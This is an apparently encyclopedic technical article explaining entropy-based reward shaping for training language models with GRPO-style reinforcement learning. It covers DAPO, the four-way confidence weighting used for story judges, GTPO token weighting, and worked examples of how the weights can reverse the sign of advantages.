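# Entropy-based reward shaping for language models: giving more weight to confident errors and uncertain correct answers

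## How does reinforcement learning update a language model, and what does entropy measure?

Entropy-based reward shaping is a family of techniques for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for them, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is right. Entropy-based shaping also takes into account how confident the model was while writing. It corrects confident wrong answers more strongly, reinforces uncertain right answers more, and reinforces confident right answers less. Most of these techniques modify an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close variant, and measure confidence by the entropy of the model's next-token distribution.

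### From a prompt to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampling procedure draws one token from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so here the language model is the policy and the next token is the action. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far.

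A rollout is one complete answer sampled during training. When it ends, a checking program compares its final answer with the known solution and returns a reward, typically 1 for right and 0 or −1 for wrong. Earlier tokens receive no separate reward. *STARE* (Luo, Sun et al., 2026) describes this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the dominant way to train language models for complex reasoning after their initial training on text. The method is difficult because an answer may contain thousands of tokens, and the training algorithm must use a single reward to decide how to treat all of them.

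The policy gradient turns that number into a change of parameters. For a prompt *x* and a rollout *y*, it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

where *J* is the average reward, θ stands for the model's parameters and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the rollout. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which the parameters must move to make this rollout more likely. The advantage *A* is a signed number that sets how far to move and which way: a positive advantage reinforces the rollout, a negative one suppresses it. Since the probability of a rollout is the product of its token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient splits into one term per token, each multiplied by the advantage.

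Training algorithms subtract a baseline, roughly the reward expected on that prompt, from the raw reward. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantage in its basic form as the reward minus this baseline. Without the baseline, if rewards were 1 and 0, wrong answers would produce no update, and a right answer to a trivial question would get the same push as a right answer to a hard one.

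The effect at a single position is easy to work out. The model first gives each token a raw score, a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. In the analysis by Luo and colleagues, a small step of size η after sampling token *a* changes the logit of each token *v* by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\, A\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=a] - \pi_v\big)$$

Take an advantage of +1. If the sampled token had probability 0.97, its logit rises by 0.03η; if it had probability 0.01, its logit rises by 0.99η. The same asymmetry holds with the sign reversed, so a token that the model wrote with near certainty in a wrong answer gets only a faint push downward. (In a real network all positions share the same parameters, so updates at one position also leak into others, and the formula leaves that out.)

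### GRPO: comparing answers within a group

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), obtains its baseline from a second network, the value function, which is usually about as large as the language model itself. *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO to do without it. For each prompt the policy samples a group of *G* rollouts, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

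$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model generates eight rollouts for the same prompt and two are right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in scale. A right rollout would get +2.65 if it were the only right one of the eight, and +0.38 if seven were right.

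GRPO thus already gives extra weight to a rare success, but that weight depends only on how rare success is within the group. If the model was confident in one of the two correct rollouts and very uncertain in the other, both still get +1.73. Entropy weighting is meant to treat them differently.

GRPO also assigns the same advantage, *A_i*, to every token in a rollout. In *GTPO and GRPO-S*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that this penalizes dozens of sound steps in a derivation as much as a single mistake at the end, and gives full credit to the flawed steps behind a lucky guess.

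When all rewards in a group are equal, the gradient for that prompt is zero. If all eight rollouts are right, for example, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight are wrong. GRPO can therefore learn only from prompts on which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which is partly why it needs many rollouts per prompt. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO; DeepSeekMath used 64.

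Dividing by the standard deviation introduces what Petrenko and colleagues call a small bias, meaning that the average update no longer points exactly along the gradient of the average reward. Some related algorithms omit the division.

### Clipping and DAPO

Sampling rollouts is slow, so training usually makes several updates from one batch. After the first update, the current model differs from the one that generated the rollouts. GRPO, like PPO, therefore multiplies each token's advantage by ρ, the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one. To limit how far one batch can move the policy, it clips ρ to a band around 1, usually 0.8 to 1.2. With that band, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20 percent more likely, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20 percent less likely.

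The upper edge of this band restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. In an example from *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 could rise to 1.08. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the second token has no effective upper limit. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that raises the upper edge of the band to 1.28 and leaves the lower edge at 0.8. It also discards prompts on which every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Finally, it averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, whereas the original GRPO averaged within each answer first, which gave each token in a long answer less influence.

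The DAPO team trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The model scored 30 percent with plain GRPO and 50 percent with the full DAPO recipe. Discarding the uninformative groups produced the largest single gain, from 42 to 50 percent, while loosening the clip raised the score from 36 to 38 percent. The team added its changes one after another, so the size of each gain depends partly on the order. DAPO has since become a common starting point for other methods, including *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), which works on DAPO's filtering step.

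### Entropy and surprisal

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For the next-token distribution at position *t* it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\ln \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

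For example, if a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the likely token contributes 0.97 × 0.030 ≈ 0.03 nats to the entropy and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 4.605 ≈ 0.046, for a total of about 0.17 nats. If all four tokens have probability 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, which is the maximum for four tokens.

The surprisal of a drawn token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens the sampler could have drawn. The two are easy to confuse, but they can differ sharply at the same position.

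| Distribution | Entropy | Surprisal if the first token comes up | Surprisal if the fourth token comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 4.61 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The sampler draws one of the three rare tokens from the peaked distribution 3 percent of the time. The position then has low entropy, but the token has very high surprisal, more than three times that of any token from the uniform distribution. A method that weights tokens by entropy treats these rare tokens as confident, while a method that weights them by surprisal treats them as the most uncertain tokens in the answer. Tan and colleagues weight by entropy and Luo and colleagues select tokens by surprisal, so results from one method may not hold for the other.

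For a whole answer, the usual measure is the average of the token entropies:

$$\bar H(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t$$

This average tends to be small because much of any text is almost fully predictable from what precedes it. If 950 of 1,000 positions have almost zero entropy and the other 50 have the same entropy as the uniform example above, the answer's entropy is only 0.07. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model worked on mathematics problems, entropy was higher on words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checked its own work. Differences in answer entropy can therefore come from a few decision points.

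High entropy can also come from a choice between interchangeable words. A model may split its probability between "so" and "thus" while being certain of the number that follows, and entropy includes that uncertainty like any other. Low entropy means that the next token was predictable to the model, which doesn't tell us whether the answer is likely to be right. In entropy weighting, a wrong answer with low entropy is called a confident error.

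### Pass@k and entropy collapse

A policy that spreads its probability over several approaches to a problem may do no better on a single attempt than one that always takes the same approach, yet do much better over many. Pass@k captures the difference. It is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing *n* answers, with *n* at least as large as *k*, counting the *c* correct ones, and computing

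$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* answers that contain no correct one. With two right answers out of eight, Pass@1 is 0.25 and Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The more obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Their own model, an early code-writing system called Codex, solved 28.8 percent of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2 percent with a hundred.

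Reinforcement learning tends to raise Pass@1 and reduce this reserve. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and tracked its average token entropy. It began at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within the first fifty steps and was soon close to zero. This fall is called entropy collapse, and it comes mainly from repeatedly reinforcing tokens that are already likely under the policy. The DAPO team saw the effect in its rollouts, where all the answers in a group were nearly identical for some prompts.

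This is a serious problem for GRPO, because identical answers earn identical rewards, which give zero advantage, so learning stalls on any prompt whose rollouts no longer differ. Petrenko and colleagues describe the usual outcome as a better Pass@1 but a worse Pass@k than the original model's, because the policy has dropped correct solutions that were less probable.

### Bonus, reward or weight

Entropy can enter training in quite different ways, and methods with similar names may have opposite effects.

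An *entropy bonus* is a term β*H* added to the objective that training maximises, where *H* is the sum of the token entropies and β is a small coefficient. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.01 in the version they use for comparison. The bonus adds β∇*H* to the gradient, which directly pushes the model toward flatter, more uncertain distributions. It does this at every position, including those with only one sensible token, and Xu and colleagues warn that entropy may grow too far late in training.

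An *entropy reward* replaces or supplements the score for whether the answer is correct. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward a model with its negative average entropy and use no answer key. However, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that such a reward can make a model repeat itself endlessly.

An *entropy weight*, the subject here, is a multiplier on a reward or an advantage that comes from somewhere else. At the level of a token, the update becomes

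$$w(H_t)\cdot A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The program computes *w* from the entropy and then treats it as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. The update therefore has no ∇*H* term and doesn't directly push entropy up or down. The weight only scales an update that training would have made to the token anyway. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about the gradient in their own method, which adds a fixed entropy term to the advantage instead of multiplying the advantage by a weight.

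Suppose a position in a correct answer has the uniform four-token distribution. An entropy bonus works to keep the distribution uniform, whereas an entropy weight above 1 makes the sampled token gain probability faster, so the position becomes less uncertain than it would under plain GRPO.

The weight's effect also depends on where it is applied. If it multiplies the advantages, a group of eight right answers still contributes nothing to the update, because their advantages are all zero. If it multiplies the rewards before GRPO compares them, the eight rewards are no longer equal, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even slight differences into advantages of ordinary size. Training would then favour some right answers over others purely because of their entropy.

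### Potential-based shaping and the guarantee that entropy weights lack

Reward shaping, which is much older than language models, means adding rewards to those that define the task, usually to speed up learning. A well-known problem is that an agent can collect the added rewards without completing the task. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that must reach a goal. Each step earns a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then earn a net +1, so the agent earns more by riding in circles forever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, the learning agent did circle its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

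Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found the exact condition that rules such failures out, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and add to each transition from state *s* to state *s′* the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. Moving toward the goal now earns a gain in potential, and moving back forfeits it, so circling brings no profit. The proof takes the equation for the best achievable return from each action and subtracts Φ(*s*) from both sides. What remains is the same equation for the shaped task. Every action available in a state has lost the same amount, so the best action is still the best.

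The condition is also necessary. Ng and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves the corresponding theorem for training with an entropy bonus.

Entropy weights do not have this form. Without discounting, the potentials along an answer cancel in pairs. With the potential of the finished state fixed at zero, the total added reward is −Φ(prompt). This total is the same for every answer to the prompt, so GRPO would remove it when subtracting the group mean. An entropy weight has to give different totals to different answers to have any effect.

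Entropy-based reward shaping can change which policy scores highest. Suppose a confident right answer earns 1, an uncertain right answer 1.3 and an uncertain wrong answer −1. A policy that is always right and always confident averages 1. A policy that is always uncertain and right nine times in ten averages 0.9 × 1.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.07, so the less accurate policy scores higher. The scheme of Tan and colleagues prevents a policy from gaining reward in this way because it sets each right answer's weight relative to the other right answers in the group and, with suitable settings, leaves their combined reward unchanged, though two equally correct answers to the same prompt still earn different amounts.

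Entropy weights don't necessarily do harm. Multiplying the advantage by a positive weight keeps its sign, so in a group with both right and wrong answers, the update still favors the right ones and penalizes the wrong ones, but by different amounts than it would without the weights.

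## How does the four-way weighting of answers work?

The simplest version of entropy weighting for whole answers comes from *Rewarding Creativity*, a paper on storytelling by Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba. They sort every sampled answer into one of four classes, according to whether it is right and whether the model was confident, and multiply its reward by a fixed number for that class. Their goal is a model that writes good stories, but they describe using the weighting to train a second model, a judge that compares stories.

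### What "correct" means for a judge of stories

Unlike a mathematics problem, a story has no answer key. The judge is a language model that reads character profiles, the plot so far, an outline of what should come next, and two candidate continuations. It writes an analysis of both, then gives a verdict on which is better. A program returns +1 if the verdict matches a stored label and −1 if it doesn't. An answer is therefore correct when the judge picks the continuation labelled as better, regardless of how good its analysis is.

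The labels come from professional screenwriters and commercial models. The screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories. Li and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro, a commercial model from Google, judge each pair twice, once in each order. On about 1,400 pairs, its verdict was the same both times and matched the screenwriters' verdict. The team used those pairs for an initial round of supervised training and the roughly 2,600 others for reinforcement learning. It then added pairs without human labels, keeping only those on which several commercial models agreed in both orders.

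So a correct verdict can be one that matches a screenwriter's label on a pair that confused a strong model, or one that matches the label from a panel of models on a pair they all found clear. Some of the screenwriters' labels on the difficult pairs are probably matters of taste. A confident verdict that differs from such a label still counts as a confident error, so the weighting amplifies a correction that may be unwarranted.

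### The threshold and the four weights

For each answer, the program computes the entropy at every token and combines these values into a single number *H*. Li and colleagues do not specify whether they take the average or the sum. It matters, because under a sum a long answer counts as uncertain merely for being long. The threshold is the median of *H* over all answers in the training batch, across all prompts. An answer at or below the median counts as confident, and one above it as uncertain. The shaped reward is

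$$r' = w \cdot r, \qquad r \in \{-1, +1\}$$

with these weights:

| Class | Weight *w* | Reward *r* | Shaped reward *r′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Uncertain error | 1.0 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Confident correct | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Uncertain correct | 1.5 | +1 | +1.5 |

All four classes occur in practice. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) finds that, across several models, right answers have lower entropy on average than wrong ones, but many wrong answers have low entropy and many right ones have high entropy.

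Because the threshold is a median, half of the answers in a batch always count as confident and the other half as uncertain, even when the judge is nearly certain of them all. The median covers answers to different prompts, so all the answers to one easy prompt may count as confident.

*H* measures uncertainty across the whole answer, not just in the verdict. The judge's answers are 1,500 to 3,000 tokens long, and the verdict takes up only a few of them, so unpredictable wording in the analysis can make *H* high even when the verdict was never in doubt.

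### A worked group of eight

Li and colleagues compute the advantage by subtracting the group's mean from each shaped reward. They don't divide by the standard deviation, although their summary of GRPO includes that step. Their default group size is eight because the judge's accuracy improved little with larger groups.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to one prompt: five confident and correct, two uncertain and correct, and one confident but wrong. Without weights, the rewards add up to 6 and the mean is 0.75. With weights, they add up to 2.5 + 3 − 1.5 = 4 and the mean is 0.5.

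| Class | Number | Advantage without weights | Advantage with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident correct | 5 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Uncertain correct | 2 | +0.25 | +1.0 |
| Confident error | 1 | −1.75 | −2.0 |

The five confident correct answers no longer contribute to the update. The uncertain correct answers and the confident error all have a weight of 1.5, but the uncertain correct answers are reinforced four times as strongly as before, while the error's penalty grows by only a seventh. The weights are a poor guide to the effect because changing one reward also changes the mean that the program subtracts from all of them.

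With rewards of +1 and −1, multiplying by these weights is the same as adding a fixed amount for each type of answer. A confident correct answer goes from +1 to +0.5 and a confident error from −1 to −1.5, so both lose 0.5. An uncertain correct answer gains 0.5, and an uncertain error stays at −1. Subtracting the group mean cancels any amount that all answers share, so we can add 0.5 to every reward without changing the advantages. Confident answers then have their original rewards, uncertain correct answers have a bonus of 1.0, and uncertain errors have a bonus of 0.5.

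In other words, the four-way rule gives exactly the same advantages as plain rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty, with a larger bonus for right answers than for wrong ones. (This equivalence, like the other worked numbers here, follows from the published formula; Li and colleagues do not discuss it.)

A confident error gets a stronger correction only if some other answer in its group was uncertain. In a group of four right and four wrong answers, all on the confident side of the median, plain rewards give advantages of +1 and −1. The weighted rewards are +0.5 and −1.5. Subtracting their mean of −0.5 gives +1 and −1 again, so the weights have no effect. If all eight answers are uncertain instead, every advantage grows by a quarter.

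### When the weights reverse the sign

In plain GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, right answers never get a negative advantage and wrong answers never get a positive one. Weighting the rewards before subtracting the mean removes this guarantee.

The clearest cases are groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which give no training signal under plain GRPO. Suppose all eight answers are right, four confident and four uncertain. The confident answers get a shaped reward of +0.5 and the uncertain ones get +1.5. The mean is 1.0, so the confident answers have an advantage of −0.5 and the uncertain ones +0.5. Training would then make the confident answers less likely, even though they are right. If all eight are wrong, with the same split, the confident answers get a shaped reward of −1.5 and the uncertain ones get −1.0. The mean is −1.25, so the uncertain answers have an advantage of +0.25,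 and training would make them more likely even though they are wrong.

Mixed groups can show the same reversal. A confident correct answer gets a negative advantage whenever

$$n_{\text{uncertain correct}} > 1.5\, n_{\text{uncertain error}} + 2\, n_{\text{confident error}}$$

where each *n* is the number of such answers in the group. The worked group of eight sits exactly on this boundary, with two uncertain correct answers and one confident error, which is why its confident correct answers came out at zero. Make one more of the correct answers uncertain, and the remaining four confident ones fall to −0.125. For an uncertain error to get a positive advantage, the confident errors must number more than three times the confident correct answers plus five times the uncertain correct ones. That is rarer, but it can happen on hard prompts: with one confident correct answer, five confident errors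 and two uncertain errors, the uncertain errors get +0.125. Uncertain correct answers and confident errors never change sign, since they have the highest and lowest possible rewards.

This matters more often when more groups are unanimous. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems and found that unanimous groups made up roughly 30 to 99 percent of each batch. The share may well differ for story judging, but Li and colleagues' formula doesn't remove such groups.

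Dividing by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, would make the reversals larger. The standard deviation is 0.5 in the all-correct group and 0.25 in the all-wrong group, so the advantages become +1 and −1 in both. Weights of 1.00 and 1.01 would produce the same advantages. In a group of seven confident errors and one uncertain error, the uncertain error would get +2.65, the same advantage that ordinary GRPO gives to the only correct answer in a group of eight.

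*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this problem in language-model agents that earn a small extra reward for predictions. When every attempt at a task fails, differences in this small reward can still dominate the advantage. The paper measures advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, which are possible because its training code standardises over as many as 200 individual steps rather than a handful of answers.

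In mixed groups, the division can reverse or remove the intended effect of the weights. In the worked group, the confident error has an advantage of −2.65 under plain GRPO with the division and −2.31 once the rewards are weighted, so the "enhanced" weight would correct the error less strongly. When a group has only two distinct rewards, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, the division removes the weights' effect entirely, because the standardised values depend only on how many answers earned each reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives a related cancellation for a multiplier that is the same for all answers to a prompt. It avoids this by applying the multiplier after standardising, and notes that subtracting the mean without the division also preserves the multiplier.

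### Weighting advantages instead of rewards

The program can instead subtract the mean first and then multiply each advantage by its weight. Every advantage then keeps its sign, and unanimous groups still contribute nothing. In the worked group, the confident correct answers would get 0.5 × 0.25 = +0.125, the uncertain correct ones 1.5 × 0.25 = +0.375, and the confident error 1.5 × −1.75 = −2.625. This order scales the advantages in the proportions that the weights seem to imply.

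A drawback of this order is that the advantages add up to −1.25 rather than the usual zero, so the update pushes the sampled answers down more than up. Keeping the signs also doesn't guarantee that training still maximises the original reward. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that several methods that reshape advantages to improve Pass@k each implicitly maximise a substitute reward.

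Other researchers have dealt with the sign problem in several ways. Cheng and colleagues add an entropy term to the advantage but cap it at half the advantage's size, so a wrong answer's penalty can shrink by at most half and never becomes a reward.

*GDEPO* (2026) concerns formal theorem proving, where a proof checker determines whether a proof is right and extra rewards favour short, unrepetitive proofs. It notes that a verified proof can get a negative advantage when its extra rewards are low, so on prompts with a low success rate, the checker alone determines the advantage's sign. *GDEPO* rescales the extra rewards within the group to a score *S* between 0 and 1, then gives a right proof the advantage *S* and a wrong one −(1 − *S*). This yields usable updates even from unanimous groups. Le and colleagues follow the same principle in unanimous groups, where correctness sets the direction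 of the update and entropy sets only its size for each token.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, use the group mean or a fixed minimum score for correctness as the baseline, whichever is higher. They too train judges for mathematics and code, with graded rewards under which one failed answer can score higher than another. If the baseline were the group mean alone, a milder failure would be reinforced when most answers in the group failed badly, because it would score above the mean.

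With a minimum of 0, this would fix the all-wrong group under the four-way rule, where the advantages would become −1.0 and −1.5. It would not change the all-right group, because the mean there is already above the minimum. Garg and colleagues want this because, once most answers are right, they want training to favor better answers over merely acceptable ones. That is reasonable when the rewards grade quality. Under the four-way rule, though, right answers differ in reward only because of their entropy, so training would favor the less confident ones.

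The reversal is easy to miss in an earlier method that weights rewards. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) trains a theorem prover and cuts the reward of a right proof by up to a quarter, with the largest cut for the proof that the model found most probable in its group. Correctness still determines the direction of each update in many groups but not in all, although the paper says it always does because the method skips unanimous groups. The method samples 32 proofs per problem. If 31 are right and the least probable one is wrong, the most probable right proof earns about 0.75 against a group mean of about 0.84, so training pushes it down.

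### What the storytelling experiments found

Li and colleagues tested their judges on 500 pairs of stories labelled by screenwriters. Their largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with the screenwriters on 63.1 percent of the pairs after supervised training and 68.3 percent after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter judge rose from 58.2 to 64.5 percent, and the 14-billion-parameter judge from 61.8 to 66.7 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 60.0 percent. These gains are respectable, but the study includes no judge trained with the same reinforcement learning but without the weights, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the weights.

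The story writer was a 72-billion-parameter model that the team trained on an additional 30 billion tokens of story-related text, then with GRPO, using the finished judge for the rewards. People compared its stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They preferred its stories to those of the same model before reinforcement learning in 72.4 percent of comparisons, and to Gemini-2.5-Pro's in 59.1 percent. They also preferred its stories in 62.7 percent of comparisons with a version that kept the weighting but took its rewards from a conventional scoring model. All of these results concern the whole system or the judge.

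Only one comparison isolates the effect of the weighting. The team trained a second story-writing model with the same judge and algorithm, but with equal weights for all answers. Human evaluators preferred the stories of the model trained with entropy weights 58.9 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also report that the equal-weight model's reward varied more during training and was occasionally unstable, while the weighted model's reward rose smoothly, but they give no figure for the variance.

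The paper gives no margin of error for the 58.9 percent, and does not state how many comparisons it is based on or how ties were counted. If there were 300 comparisons and no ties, the 95 percent interval would run from about 53 to 64 percent, which excludes an even split. However, that interval would account only for random variation in the choice of prompts and the evaluators' votes. Two training runs with identical settings can also produce models of different quality, and comparing one run of each kind can't show how much of the difference is due to the weights.

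The comparison also switches all four weights on or off together. The benefit might come entirely from halving the weight of confident correct answers or from adding weight to uncertain correct answers, and the extra weight on confident errors might add nothing. Changing one weight at a time would settle this, as would a comparison with a plain uncertainty bonus like the one derived above, since the formula makes the two equivalent. The authors caution that the weighting may need tuning for other creative tasks.

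Li and colleagues define the rule for the judge, but the 58.9 percent result concerns the story writer, for which "correct" means something else. The judge can only compare two stories at a time, so the program picks one story in each group at random as a reference. Every other story gets +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not, and the reference gets 0. Whether a story counts as correct depends on which reference is drawn, so in a group of eight, the other seven stories are all errors if the reference is the best and all correct if it is the worst. A "confident error" is then a low-entropy story that the judge did not prefer to a randomly chosen reference. The paper's step-by-step algorithm for training the story writer contains no weighting step, so it is unclear exactly how the program applied the weights or whether it divided by the standard deviation.

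During training, the 32-billion-parameter judge reached an average reward of about 1.0, while the smaller judges levelled off between 0.3 and 0.5. An average of 1.0 means that nearly every verdict on the training pairs was right, whether the curve shows raw or weighted rewards. Half the answers count as confident, so the weighted average for a fully correct batch is also (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1.0. The same judge was right on only 68.3 percent of the test pairs. Easier training pairs may explain part of that gap, but overfitting, which the weights were meant to prevent, probably explains some of it as well. Once the answers in nearly every group are all correct, the judge has almost nothing to learn from except differences in entropy, and the formula favours uncertain answers.

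The judge's entropy rose during training, "to 8 ∼ 9" for the largest model, and Li and colleagues credit the weighting with sustaining exploration. They give no unit, and two readings of the figure imply opposite levels of exploration. It is hardly credible as an average in nats per token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which measured token entropies in written-out reasoning, found about half of all tokens below 0.01 and only a fifth above 0.672. An average of 8 nats would mean that the judge was choosing evenly among some 3,000 tokens at every position, which would produce gibberish. If the figure is instead a sum over an answer of 1,500 to 2,500 tokens, each token averages between 0.003 and 0.006 nats. The judge was then almost deterministic, far below the 0.25 nats at which Xu and colleagues' mathematics model started.

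## How is the idea applied to single tokens?

The four-way rule gives every token in an answer the same weight, so it reinforces the routine arithmetic in an uncertain correct answer as strongly as the decision that made the answer correct. Tan and colleagues weight each token separately in Group Token Policy Optimization (GTPO), which also has a whole-answer version called GRPO-S. Their paper first appeared in August 2025, and ICML, a machine-learning conference, accepted it in 2026.

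Tan and colleagues reason that an uncertain token in a correct answer should get more of the credit, because it often marks a point where the model chose between several ways forward. They assign more of the blame for a wrong answer to its confident tokens, which may belong to a mistake made with little uncertainty. Their example is a problem that requires writing 2024 as a sum of powers of two. A model trained with DAPO gets the sum wrong, carries on, and answers 64 instead of 55. They call the mistake confident, although they report no entropy for it.

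### GTPO's rewards

Suppose that *d* correct answers to a prompt are still running at position *t*, meaning that they have at least *t* tokens. The token at that position in correct answer *i* earns

$$\tilde r_{i,t} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2\, \frac{d\,H_{i,t}}{\sum_k H_{k,t}}$$

where the sum runs over those *d* answers. The fraction is the token's entropy divided by the average entropy of correct answers at the same position. In the experiments α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0.1, so a token of average entropy earns 1.1.

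The first version of GTPO gave every token in a wrong answer a reward of zero. The current version gives it a penalty that grows with the inverse of its entropy. If *h* wrong answers are still running at position *t*, the token in wrong answer *j* earns

$$\tilde r_{j,t} = -\alpha_1 - \alpha_2\, \frac{h\,/H_{j,t}}{\sum_k 1/H_{k,t}}$$

If two correct answers have entropies of 2.0 and 0.5 nats at some position, the average is 1.25. Dividing each entropy by the average gives 1.6 and 0.4, and the rewards are 1.16 and 1.04. If two wrong answers have the same entropies, the inverses are 0.5 and 2, so the uncertain token gets a reward of −1.04 and the confident one gets −1.16.

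GTPO rewards each token in a correct answer according to its entropy relative to tokens at the same position in the other correct answers. If only one sampled answer is correct, each of its tokens is compared only with itself and gets a reward of 1.1. The decision points in that answer therefore get no extra credit, although separating important tokens from routine ones would be most useful for a rare success on a hard prompt. The same thing happens at the end of the longest correct answer, after the others have finished.

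Conversely, a token with little uncertainty can earn a large bonus. Suppose eight correct answers are long enough to reach some position, where one has an entropy of 0.05 and the others 0.0001. The first earns a bonus of 1.79, far more than the token with 2.0 nats in the example above. Such comparisons must be common, since *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found that about half of all tokens have an entropy below 0.01. The same position also rarely marks the same point in two answers' reasoning. At token 300, one may be in the middle of a number while the other is starting a new line of argument, so a difference in entropy there is weak evidence about the reasoning in either answer.

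The formulas compare answers to the same prompt, but Tan and colleagues say their current implementation compares entropies across a batch, and therefore across problems. They see this as an implicit curriculum, in which problems the model can solve but is unsure about get larger updates until it becomes confident. They leave open whether a token is best compared with others at its position, with others in its own answer, or with all tokens in all answers.

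(The paper's list of settings has entropy clipped at 0.2 and 0.28. These are DAPO's limits for the probability ratio, and the paper's formulas use the same symbols for them, so the wording is probably a slip. Taken literally, it would turn both 2.0 and 0.5 into 0.28, and the two tokens in the example would earn the same.)

### How normalisation can change the sign

GTPO turns these rewards into advantages by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The choice of tokens for those two statistics decides whether the confident correct token is reinforced or suppressed. For the four tokens in the example, the possibilities are:

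| Tokens used for the mean and standard deviation | Correct, entropy 2.0 | Correct, entropy 0.5 | Wrong, entropy 2.0 | Wrong, entropy 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong tokens separately | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| All tokens, with wrong ones set to zero | +1.11 | +0.89 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All tokens, with their penalties | +1.05 | +0.94 | −0.94 | −1.05 |

Separate normalisation would remove correctness from the update, so training would reinforce uncertain tokens and suppress confident ones in both right and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues rule this out by specifying that the statistics cover "all tokens in the entire batch". Both correct tokens then have positive advantages, whether the wrong tokens are included as zeros or with their penalties.

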